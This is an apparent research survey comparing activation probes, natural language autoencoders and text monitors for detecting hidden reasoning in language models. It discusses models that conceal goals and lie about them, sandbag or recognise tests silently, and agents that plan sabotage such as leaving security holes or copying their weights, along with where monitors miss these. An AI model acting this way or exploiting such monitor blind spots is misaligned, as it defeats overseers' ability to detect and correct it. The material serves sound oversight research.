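Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn against reading the rates as degrees of belief. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test, and the choice of 50 tokens was arbitrary. The rates are useful mainly for comparing evaluations.

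### True themes, false details

A fluent explanation can be false, but its claims about the text are easy to check. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) reports a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 extracted these claims from the explanations for Opus 4.6 and compared them with the passage the model had been reading. Claims about themes were accurate 64% of the time, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for specific details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbaliser cited a chronicle that the passage does not mention. Most of the false claims were similarly related to the text.

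When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. They therefore trusted repeated themes more than isolated details. However, neighbouring activations contain much of the same information and the same verbaliser translates them all, so a systematic mistake would also recur.

All of these checks test claims about the text. A claim about the model's own reasoning, such as that it intends to mislead a grader, can't be checked against a passage, and nobody knows whether such claims are more or less accurate than claims about themes.

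### What the reconstructor can check

A false claim should do little to help rebuild an activation, so the reconstructor might be able to expose it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. But the differences were noisy, and they call the reconstructor only a weak verifier of individual claims. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly flat during training, even though the reconstructions improved.

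Šekrst and Geld argue that we should expect this from the objective. It rewards a description for identifying an activation, and a false statement can do that if its wording leads the reconstructor to the right region. Suppose an explanation mentions words like "sorry" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Mentioning those words may be enough to locate the activation, and the score would then be about the same whether or not the model was deciding to soften bad news.

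Zhang and Turner tested how far this can go by corrupting the warm start. They trained one NLA on the open model Qwen2.5-7B in the usual way, and another with a warm start on false statements that Claude wrote about each text. The second reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the first, but a judge model found only 0.7% of its claims plausible. The judge found 7.6% of the ordinary NLA's claims plausible, down from 21% before reinforcement learning.

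These results come from one small model and a small training set. Claude usually quoted the last token correctly even when it made up the rest, which may account for much of the reconstruction. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. The NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more accurate claims with an FVE of only 0.61, so FVE is a poor guide to whether an explanation is true.

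*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) measured how well the reconstructor could distinguish true explanations from false ones, using a published NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 conversations. In all 320 comparisons, the right explanation produced a reconstruction closer to the activation than an explanation from another conversation did. When the alternative was the same explanation with a single claim altered, such as "copyright" for "trademark", the original produced the closer reconstruction only 60% of the time (95% interval, 47% to 73%).

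This test assumes the original explanations are true. Zhang and Turner's results for the same target model suggest that many claims in those explanations were false, and the reconstructor had no basis for distinguishing one false claim from another. The 60% may therefore understate the reconstructor's ability to recognise a true claim. But an overseer would have to use the same unreliable explanations.

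### Could the verbaliser draw the conclusion itself?

The verbaliser is a full language model, so its output can include things it learned in its own training that are absent from the activation. Suppose an activation from the blackmail test represents an affair, a shutdown notice and an email assistant, but no suspicion of a test. A verbaliser made from Claude might associate these details with a safety test and write "constructed scenario", although the target model never made that inference.

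Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this could happen, but speculate that it is less likely than with a model that rereads the whole conversation, because the verbaliser receives only one activation. That may not restrict the verbaliser much, since one activation can contain a good deal about the text before it. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) examined earlier methods for describing activations in words and found that the descriptions often reflected the reader model's knowledge more than the target model's.

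An audit experiment has the same ambiguity. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known biases in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic reports that an AI auditor with an NLA discovered this motive in 12% to 15% of runs without seeing the training data, compared with under 3% with other tools. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the altered model, so it had learned about the biases too. It could have recognised chocolate in a recipe as one of them even if the activation did not represent that. This hardly matters for an audit, because the knowledge came from the altered model either way, but it makes the result weaker evidence of what the model represented while it wrote the recipe.

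Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, using models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the trained version and had an NLA for the original model describe the difference. For most of the models, the description revealed the word. This NLA had never learned the secret, so the word very probably came from the activations.

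*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses similar models and keeps the user's message identical across different secret words, so the message can't explain any difference between readouts. But a secret word is much simpler than a belief about being tested. For such beliefs, Denamganaï proposes giving a model two different internal states while it reads the same transcript, then using its later behaviour to check that each state was induced. A reader that could tell the two states apart would have to be using the activations rather than the transcript.

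Developers might also train readers to produce fewer invented details. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a method for this, and reports that a reader with 4 billion parameters did better on activations from larger models than readers matched to those models. A smaller reader may also have less stored knowledge to add to its descriptions, though its output can still include guesses.

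### From hypotheses to system cards

NLAs have been most convincing when they led researchers to evidence that could be checked. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA explanations mentioned the language well before the model switched to it. In one transcript, "Russian" appeared before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

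Unspoken awareness leaves no such written record, but later models continue to show signs of it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, reports that internal methods found it in about 29% of audit scenarios, and treats behaviour in the other 71% as the more reliable signal. But the NLA missed suspicions on the blackmail test, so awareness may also have gone undetected in some of that 71%. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded, and says that the model does not always put either into words. The same was true of Opus 4.8.

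*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that such assessments still underestimate evaluation awareness. It also points out that the evaluators come largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The same concern applies to the NLA for Opus 4.6, because one Claude model wrote the summaries for the warm start, the verbaliser is a copy of another, and a third judged whether the verbaliser's claims were true.

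## Text monitors and internal monitors compared on the same behaviour

An overseer who can run only one monitor has to choose between reading a model's text and reading its activations. In theory, adding activations to the text can't make a monitor worse. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) compares an ideal monitor that has only the text with one that has both. The second monitor's advantage depends on how much the activations reveal about the behaviour beyond what the text reveals. Real monitors are not ideal. A probe, which reads activations, usually learns from a few thousand labelled examples, while a text monitor is a language model with broad knowledge, so either could do better in practice.

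### Did the hint change the answer?

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested both kinds of monitor on whether they could tell if a hint had changed a model's answer. They added a hint to each question, such as "I think the answer is 18 but I'm curious to hear what you think", and showed the monitor only the run with the hint.

The label comes from running the model twice. If y₁ is the answer with the hint, y₀ the answer without it and h the hinted answer, then

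Y = 1 if y₁ ≠ y₀ and y₁ = h, and Y = 0 otherwise

Suppose the correct answer is 18. If the model answers 20 without the hint and 18 with it, Y is 1. If it answers 18 both times, Y is 0, even though its answer with the hint is the same as in the first case.

The hint is always the correct answer, because a wrong hint would make the test too easy. If the wrong hint were 25, for example, a model would almost never give that answer on its own, so one could detect reliance on the hint by checking whether the answer was 25. The hint experiment by Li and colleagues had this weakness.

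The correct hint gives monitors a different shortcut. It can change the model's answer to 18 only if the model would otherwise have got the question wrong, so a monitor can score well by judging how hard the question is for this model, without detecting the hint's influence.

### Models that reason in vectors

Ferreira and colleagues compared four versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. One answers immediately. Another first writes its reasoning as short formulas, such as "16-3-4=9" and "9*2=18", or as short sentences when the question has no numbers. The other two, CODI and SIM-CoT, have a latent chain of thought made of six vectors. At each latent step, the model uses the vector from its last layer as the next input, in place of a token's vector.

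CODI trains one network in two roles. As the teacher, the network writes out the steps and the answer. As the student, it produces the six vectors and then the answer. Training minimises

L = L(teacher) + L(student) + 20 × L(match)

The first two terms are ordinary errors in predicting text. L(match) is the difference between the two roles' activations at the colon just before the answer. The six vectors should therefore leave the network in much the same state as writing out the steps would, but no single vector has to represent a particular step. SIM-CoT adds that requirement by training a separate decoder to reconstruct the first written step from the first vector, the second from the second, and so on.

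The latent models initially used hints poorly. CODI's accuracy in mathematics fell from 55.5% to 30.7% when the prompt contained the right answer. The researchers therefore fine-tuned all four models on examples with hints until they gave the hinted answer more than 93% of the time, and saved versions along the way that relied on hints to different degrees. This allows a comparison at similar rates of reliance, but the researchers trained that reliance into the models.

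### Scores in mathematics and question answering

The prompted text monitor is Qwen3-14B. It receives the question, the hint and the response, and judges whether the reasoning justifies the answer independently of the hint. The trained text monitor is a language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. For the latent models, this monitor can also receive words that the logit lens or SIM-CoT's decoder extracts from the six vectors.

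The probe reads activations at the answer tokens in six layers. Its score is

score = Σₗ cₗ Σᵢ wₗ,ᵢ vₗ,ᵢ + b

where vₗ,ᵢ is the evidence from token i at layer l, wₗ,ᵢ is the weight the probe assigns to that token, and cₗ is the weight of the layer.

The table gives average AUROC. The monitors were trained on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and everyday multiple-choice questions (ECQA). The "new" columns give their scores on two other datasets, SVAMP for mathematics and SIQA for questions about social situations. The scores on the original datasets are calculated from the new scores and the reported changes, so they may be off by 0.01.

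| Model | Monitor | Mathematics | New mathematics | Questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | Trained text | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| No reasoning | Probe | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Written reasoning | Prompted text | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Written reasoning | Trained text | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Written reasoning | Probe | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
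| CODI | Trained text, answer only | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| CODI | Trained text with logit lens | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| CODI | Probe | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| SIM-CoT | Trained text, answer only | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| SIM-CoT | Trained text with logit lens | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| SIM-CoT | Trained text with decoder | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| SIM-CoT | Probe | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

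When the model writes out its reasoning, the text monitor matches the probe in mathematics but does much worse in question answering. The probe is the most consistent monitor overall, though for SIM-CoT it drops to little better than guessing on the new questions.

The first row of the table suggests that a monitor can score well largely by judging how difficult a question is for the model. The model in that row writes no reasoning, so the text monitor has only the question, the hint and the answer, yet it scores 0.87 in mathematics. It is probably recognising questions that the model would have got wrong without the hint. The probe may be doing the same to some extent. The study did not test whether the activations it reads represent the hint's influence or only the model's difficulty with the question.

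### Contradictions between the steps and the answer

The text monitors do well in mathematics because when a model takes its answer from the hint, the answer often contradicts the model's own steps. In one case, the last step gives 80 but the final answer is 60. Ferreira and colleagues found such a mismatch in 79% of cases where the hint had changed the answer, and in 4% of other cases. In question answering, they counted a mismatch when the reasoning never mentioned the chosen option, such as when the reasoning is that a comforter belongs in a bedroom but the answer is "living room". They found this in 26% of cases where the hint had changed the answer, and in 7% of other cases.

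A rule that flagged every mismatch and did nothing else would have an AUROC of

(1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2

This gives about 0.88 in mathematics and 0.60 in question answering. The prompted monitor scored 0.88 and 0.67, so in mathematics it may have done little more than spot mismatches.

Mismatches between reasoning and answer are easier to spot in arithmetic, where a calculation that ends in 80 does not support the answer 60, than in everyday questions, where a model can write a plausible sentence in favour of almost any option. To check that mismatches matter, the researchers took the question-answering cases where the hint had changed the answer and replaced the reasoning with reasoning from a random example. The trained text monitor's AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.82. This shows that the monitor can use a mismatch, but the researchers altered only the positive cases, so any sign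 of misplaced text would have revealed the label.

More capable models may leave fewer contradictions between their written reasoning and their answers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backward from a hinted answer to a cosine problem, the steps it invented led to that answer, so there was no mismatch for a text monitor to find.

### What the latent vectors contain

In mathematics, giving the text monitor the logit lens's words for the six latent vectors raised its AUROC from 0.81 to 0.89 for both latent models. The words were noisy but often included numbers from the calculation. They didn't help in question answering. SIM-CoT's decoder produced "People tend to go to a vacation in a house" for questions about gold reserves, fish and snakes. The latent vectors may have held little reasoning to decode, since earlier studies found that models answer such questions just as well without them.

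Even when the vectors do contain reasoning, some steps may be missing. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used CODI to train a three-layer model on calculations with known intermediate values:

s₁ = x₁

sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1 (mod 50)

Here "mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. With the inputs 6, 7 and 4, s₂ is 43 and s₃ is 173, which leaves a remainder of 23.

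On such two-step problems, the logit lens found s₂ in all six latent vectors, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71, but only the early vectors affected the answer when patched. The researchers changed the input x₂, then restored the original activation at one position at a time. Restoring the first latent vector recovered the right answer in about 80% of cases, and restoring the second did so in about 70% when they patched the earlier layers. Restoring later vectors never did. A readout of the last vector would therefore find s₂ where patching has no effect.

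With three steps, the vectors contained both intermediate values. With 4 to 31 steps, Liang and Pan could reliably decode only the last one or two intermediate values. Allowing up to 20 latent vectors instead of six did not change this.

The model may not need the missing values, so they need not be hidden somewhere else. Multiplying by 10 modulo 50 leaves only five possible results, so most of the information from earlier steps no longer affects the answer. Of the 49 possible multipliers, only 20 preserve all the information, and the chance of three such multipliers in a row is (20/49)³, or about 7%. The model can therefore usually work from the last few inputs. With a prime modulus such as 41, where every multiplier preserves all the information, the model's accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate value could no longer be decoded. This is a tiny model on an artificial task,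 but it shows that a latent chain of thought need not contain one vector for each step a person would write.

### Predicting the answer before the text discloses it

The probes in the hint experiment read the activations after the model has given its answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how early a monitor can predict a model's answer. They ran DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall across 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions.

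The researchers cut each chain of thought at many points and predicted the final answer from what came before the cut. A probe predicted it from the activations. In forced answering, the model itself had to choose an option immediately. The text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, named the option the text favoured, or replied "N/A" if it favoured none.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning of the reasoning, while the text monitor reached similar accuracy only later. Averaged over all positions, the probe predicted R1's final answer 88% of the time. On GPQA-Diamond, the same probe was right 68% of the time without further training, and all three methods improved gradually as the reasoning went on.

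To put a number on this difference, Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the text monitor's accuracy rose:

performativity = average of |Δprobe − Δmonitor|

For R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, so difficulty made less difference. A value near zero means the two accuracies rise at about the same pace, though the probe may still be more accurate throughout.

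How hard a task is for the particular model also seems to matter. On MMLU-Redux, the accuracy of a probe on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. Both patterns fit the view that text is most informative when a model needs it to reach the answer.

The gap overstates the advantage of internal access, however, because the text monitor was told not to solve the question. R1 gets most MMLU questions right, so a capable monitor that was free to solve them could often have predicted R1's answer before R1 wrote anything. The experiment therefore measures only when R1's choice can be read from its text.

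The probe might also have computed answers that R1 had not yet reached. A control probe trained on random labels did no better than chance, but this is weak evidence against that possibility, because such a probe would be unlikely to predict real answers to new questions anyway. Forced answering is more convincing because it needs no trained probe and shows that the model can already produce the answer.

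### Is the rest of the text idle?

If the answer is available early, the text that follows may not affect it. Stopping R1 once the probe was 95% confident preserved 97% of its accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68% of the tokens. But in one example, the probe was 90% confident in an answer that fits Python 2. The model later wrote that the question was about Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to a different answer. An overseer who relied on the earlier reading would have mispredicted the model's answer.

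R1's expressions of doubt were also at least partly genuine. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more from start to finish. Those responses had 0.020 instances of backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisation per step, compared with 0.045 in the others.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of the later text more directly in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They looked for the sentence after which a model's confidence in its answer jumps, using only questions where reasoning improved the result. In Gemma-4-26B this sentence came after 13% to 23% of the tokens, and in GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. They then altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics problems.

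| Share of numbers altered | Same answer, numbers altered before the jump | Same answer, numbers altered after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text after the jump clearly matters less than the text before it, but altering half its numbers still changed the answer in 28% of runs. The comparison also exaggerates the contrast, because when Scalena and colleagues altered the earlier numbers, they deleted everything after the jump, so the model had no later text from which to recover. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) likewise found that the steps after an answer locks in are redundant on average, though an average can hide the rare case where a final check catches a mistake.

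A probe that seems to detect a decision may only be detecting the next word. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examined activations from Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong candidate on the way to a right answer. A probe for the candidate about to appear was correct 97% of the time, while a probe for the final answer was correct 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected from guessing. But on MMLU questions, with Qwen3-8B and a different kind of probe, the final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate. That setting is closer to the one in *Reasoning Theater*, so the objection is weaker there. Because the two experiments used different models, tasks and probes, it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

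Steering experiments give some evidence that early representations influence both a model's decision and the text that appears to lead to it. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, decoded whether a model would call an external tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. Steering along the decoded direction reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark, so the influence is sometimes small. When a decision was reversed, the text often justified the new one. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also changed models' answers by steering along directions found before the reasoning began.

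### Reading a probe at every token

A probe's output can change as the model reasons, and the course of those changes may be informative. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, tracked a probe through the prompt and chain of thought of seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The probe predicts whether the final response will be harmful. For one layer, its output at token t is

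uₜ = max(φ(h₁), …, φ(hₜ))

pₜ = σ(w · uₜ + b)

Here hᵢ is the activation at token i and φ is a small network that turns it into a list of features. The maximum keeps the highest value of each feature so far, and σ converts the result into a probability. The weights w can be negative, so pₜ can fall as well as rise. The full version combines several layers, and a second classifier then uses properties of the whole curve, such as its trend and final level.

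Keeping the maximum gave an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.720 for probes that read only the last token. On the main test set, the best of three prompted text monitors averaged 0.82 across the seven models, while a probe that used the maximum and was trained on existing labelled conversations averaged 0.92.

The activations may not account for all of that gap. The text monitors saw only the chain of thought, while the probe also had access to the prompt. The probe's training data, WildGuardMix, came from the same project as the classifier that labelled the responses, so the probe may have learned that classifier's conventions.

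The most important cases for oversight are those where the chain of thought looks safe but the response is harmful. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the final probe reading and the classifier that used the whole curve each caught about 40% of these cases, with no significant difference between the two. The curve was more useful on unfamiliar data. In the 34 of 112 model-dataset combinations where the final reading had an AUROC below 0.70, using the curve raised AUROC by 0.217 on average. Some of those initial AUROCs were below 0.5, meaning the probe tended to rank harmless responses above harmful ones. For Gemma-4-12B on one dataset, AUROC rose from 0.31 to 0.80.

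Chrabąszcz and colleagues also used a classifier to predict whether a model would get a mathematics problem wrong. Its predictions were nearly as good after 5% of the chain of thought as at the end, so it may mostly detect how difficult the problem is. It transferred unevenly between datasets. Training it on competition problems instead of school problems lowered AUROC on the school problems by 0.187, while the reverse swap lowered AUROC on the competition problems by only 0.033.

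### Conditions for a fair comparison

For a fair comparison, both monitors need the same labels, the same training data and equal false-alarm rates, and researchers should test them on new domains and count their costs. None of the three studies that compare the two kinds of monitor meets all five conditions. (Liang and Pan did not test a text monitor.)

| Study | Same labels | Same training data | Equal false-alarm rates | New domains | Costs counted |
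|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | Yes | Roughly, for the trained monitors | No | Yes | No |
| Boppana and colleagues | Partly, since the text monitor could abstain | No | No | Yes, but still multiple choice | Only tokens saved by stopping early |
| Chrabąszcz and colleagues | Yes | No | Only between probes | Mainly for probes | Only for probes |

A probe might outperform a prompted text monitor because it was trained on labelled examples, so a fair comparison also needs a trained text monitor. In the question-answering part of the hint experiment, the trained text monitor had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.67 for the prompted monitor and 0.81 for the probe, so lack of training doesn't explain the probe's lead there. The mathematics comparison is less certain because the text monitor may not have been trained on the 1,000 additional problems that the researchers describe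 as training data for the probes.

AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but an overseer has to choose one. If 20 of 10,000 transcripts contain sabotage, a false-alarm rate of 1% means reviewing about 100 harmless transcripts. At that rate, two monitors that both have an AUROC of 0.9 could catch very different numbers of the sabotage transcripts. *Did you lie?* (2026), a comparison of lie detectors, set the probes' thresholds so that they flagged 1% of ordinary responses, but chose the text monitor's threshold by judgement. A difference in how many lies the probes and the text monitor catch could therefore come from the thresholds alone.

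Tests on new domains can change which monitor looks better. In question answering, the probe kept its lead on new questions for three of the four models in the hint experiment, but for SIM-CoT the probe fell from about level with the text monitors to well below most of them. These tests kept the same type of hint, so a leaked answer in a file would be a harder test of whether the monitors can detect reliance on hints in general.

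The two methods also need different resources. A text monitor runs a second language model on every transcript. A probe adds little computation to each run, but it requires access to the activations and usually has to be trained again for each model. For Qwen3-8B, Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained their probe in 1.6 GPU-hours, compared with 44.8 for training a separate probe on each of the 36 layers. They did not report what the text monitors cost to run, so readers cannot tell from their figures which method catches more for the same money.

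## What internal methods cover and how to combine them with reading the text

Each of the four kinds of hidden computation now has at least one method that detects some of it. The methods have different requirements, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

| Hidden computation | Best method so far | What it recovers | Strength of evidence | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
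| Steps or planned words within a forward pass | Jacobian lens or attribution graph, then a swap of the concept it finds | Middle steps such as "Texas", planned words such as "rabbit" | Good in selected cases, where swaps change the answer to match | Activations and a way to edit them; for graphs, a trained transcoder and human time for each prompt | Steps with no one-token name, and answers that skip the middle step |
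| Calculation over filler tokens | Logit lens at the filler positions, with a judge model to read the list | Hidden numbers or names in 82% to 94% of correctly answered questions | Good that the model uses these positions, weaker on what they carry | Activations and hundreds of similar prompts, but no labels or training | Anything the output layer cannot turn into tokens |
| Reasoning passed on as vectors | Probe for a known target, logit lens for single steps | Whether a hint changed the answer; the last one or two values of a calculation | Weak, from very small models | Activations, plus labelled examples for the probe | Earlier steps of long calculations, and behaviour without labels |
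| Beliefs and aims that the text omits | Natural language autoencoder to suggest them, probe to detect known ones | Suspicion of a test; lies | Moderate, since changes in conditions move the readout as expected | Two further trained models for the autoencoder, labelled examples for the probe | Suspicions the readout skips, and aims that are inactive during the check |

Internal methods work best in cases where an overseer has the least need of them, because the text already looks suspicious. For example, an overseer can fairly easily recover the numbers a model computes while writing a row of dots, but the dots are themselves a warning sign. To find the omissions in the last row of the table, an overseer must either have examples of the belief in advance or rely on a readout that is partly made up.

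### Plans that no single word names

An agent might intend to leave a security hole alone until the reviewer has approved the code. No single token expresses that plan, so a lens might return "hole", "review" and "later", which would fit an honest plan to fix the hole after the review just as well. A natural language autoencoder could put the words into a sentence, but the sentence might describe an intent the agent doesn't have. A probe doesn't need a word for the plan, but it does need labelled examples, so someone must have thought of the plan already. The causal evidence for latent planning is also about much smaller plans, such as which rhyme to use or which noun to put after "an".

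### Goals spread over many passes

Most of these readouts describe one activation or one forward pass. An agent may run for millions of passes, and its goal may matter in only a few of them, or slightly in all of them.

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, faced a simpler version of this problem at Google DeepMind. Their probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. A linear probe that averaged its score over all tokens missed 99% of these requests in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. A probe that took a weighted average within every window of ten tokens and kept the highest result missed 3%. The second method suits a harmful request, which sits in one place, but a goal that leaves a faint trace at thousands of tokens might not stand out in any window.

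In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) studied agents on long tasks. In some runs, they told the agent to carry out a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. After each tool call, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared a probe's score after the reply "Yes" with its score after "No". On 14 scenarios from the sabotage benchmark SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest text monitor. The gap was wider at a fixed threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless steps, where one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the largest Qwen model's harmful steps than the text monitor did.

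These text monitors read the agent's actions but not its reasoning or its system prompt. The probe read activations from a model that had seen its instructions, so it may have picked up information about those instructions as well as the agent's internal state. Steps were labelled harmful only from the agent's first action on the side task, although the agent had information about the task from the start, so detecting the plan earlier would have lowered a probe's score.

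### Targets without a probe

Developers have to decide in advance which concepts to monitor, and *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) warns that any they overlook become blind spots. One way to avoid this is to monitor something that many kinds of misbehaviour share. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose statements that the model believes to be false. If asked, an agent would have to lie to hide that it had stolen a password, hidden a bug or copied its own weights, so one probe might cover all three.

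They trained their probes on about 153,000 conversations, roughly half of which contain a falsehood. The transcripts of these conversations generally show whether the model's statement is false, but the probes also worked when the transcript did not show this. In one test, two models each denied having a particular hidden goal, and one was telling the truth while the other was lying. A reader could not have told from the transcripts which model was lying, but the probe separated the two models' activations with an AUROC of 0.995.

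Over eight models with hidden goals, the probe's median AUROC was 0.908. A much simpler readout, which compared the probabilities the model gave to an admission and to a denial, did as well, with a median of 0.913. Both readouts fail when the model does not represent itself as having the goal. The researchers trained one model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. When the system prompt marked the user as an enterprise customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials at a 2% false-alarm rate. When the prompt marked the user as a free customer, the model behaved normally and the probe flagged 2% of its denials, so an audit that tested only the free tier would have found nothing. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model in this role "believes" it has no hidden goal.

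Other results on lie detection are mixed. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, but concludes that this is not enough for a robust defence. EleutherAI's retrospective on a lie-detection competition describes the performance of probes as "highly situational". The probes worked fairly well within single scenarios, but outside their training data they could respond to things irrelevant to the conversation. Small text monitors performed better than the organisers had expected. One advantage was that a judge model could use its own knowledge to estimate the suspect model's knowledge.

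### Models that outsiders cannot open

All the methods in the table need activations, which outsiders cannot get for closed models. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that evaluators who see only inputs and outputs miss too much, and that access to the model's internals allows far more scrutiny. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends input-output access, arguing that it lets auditors test statistical hypotheses about a system, protects trade secrets and private data, and makes audits more efficient and easier to standardise.

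The thyroid experiment supports the second position for hidden computation, because Bürger and colleagues needed only outputs to expose an influence that the reasoning almost never mentioned. But an auditor who works this way has to suspect a particular influence and run the model many times. The method also works only for things the auditor can delete from a prompt, which excludes the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, argues that outside evaluators need access to internals to detect when a model is aware of a test but doesn't say so.

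Outsiders may not have the raw text either. Li and colleagues distinguish four tiers of access: activations, the raw chain of thought, a summary of it, and the explanation in the user interface. If a provider releases only a summary, that summary may omit the hesitation and self-correction that a monitor would need, and may sound more coherent than the original reasoning.

### Flagging when either monitor fires

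Suppose an overseer has 10,000 transcripts, 100 of them bad (the numbers are invented). A text monitor catches 60 of the bad ones and falsely flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones (1%). A probe catches 70 of the bad ones and falsely flags 198 harmless ones (2%). The overseer could flag a transcript if either monitor fires, or only if both do. The number of bad transcripts each rule catches depends on how many both monitors miss.

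| How the misses overlap | Caught if either fires | Caught only if both fire |
|---|---|---|
| Nested: the text monitor misses everything the probe misses, and more | 70 | 60 |
| Independent | 88 | 42 |
| Disjoint: no transcript escapes both | 100 | 30 |

In the independent case, a bad transcript escapes both monitors with a probability of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so flagging on either catches 88. If the false alarms are independent as well, their number is

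99 + 198 − (9,900 × 0.01 × 0.02) ≈ 295

The overseer would therefore review 383 transcripts to find 88 bad ones. Requiring both monitors to flag a transcript leaves about 2 false alarms, so the overseer would review 44 transcripts and find 42 bad ones. That rule makes sense for a drastic automatic response, such as shutting an agent down in the middle of a task. It works poorly for finding rare sabotage because it misses more than either monitor alone.

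Some of the 18 extra catches over the probe alone come from allowing more false alarms, rather than from the text monitor. Flagging whenever either monitor fires has a false-alarm rate of about 3%, and the probe alone would probably also catch more than 70 at that rate if its threshold were loosened. The combination is better only if it catches more than the best single monitor does with the same 295 false alarms.

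In practice, two monitors' misses probably overlap more than chance would predict, but without one set containing the other. Some bad behaviour is hard for any monitor to recognise, such as a bug that could be an honest mistake. Two monitors may also miss the same cases if the same model labelled their training data. An overseer can't calculate the overlap from the monitors' separate AUROCs, and has to run both on the same labelled transcripts and count the bad ones that both miss. Training a model against a monitor can also make the monitor useless, because the model may learn to avoid detection instead of the behaviour.

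### Letting the cheap monitor call the costly one

A language model that reads every transcript can cost nearly as much to run as the model it monitors, while a probe costs almost nothing. Kramár and colleagues therefore let the probe decide the clear cases. If p is its score and τ₁ and τ₂ are two thresholds, the rule is

p ≤ τ₁: treat the prompt as harmless

τ₁ < p < τ₂: ask a language model

p ≥ τ₂: treat the prompt as harmful

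They chose the thresholds to minimise a weighted error, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was the second stage, it had to read only about 8% of the prompts, and the two monitors combined had a lower error than either alone. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence is stronger for the reduction in prompts read than for the gain in accuracy.

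The two monitors did make different mistakes. Each missed 8.6% of short, direct attacks, but they diverged on other kinds:

| Kind of attack | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Existing jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
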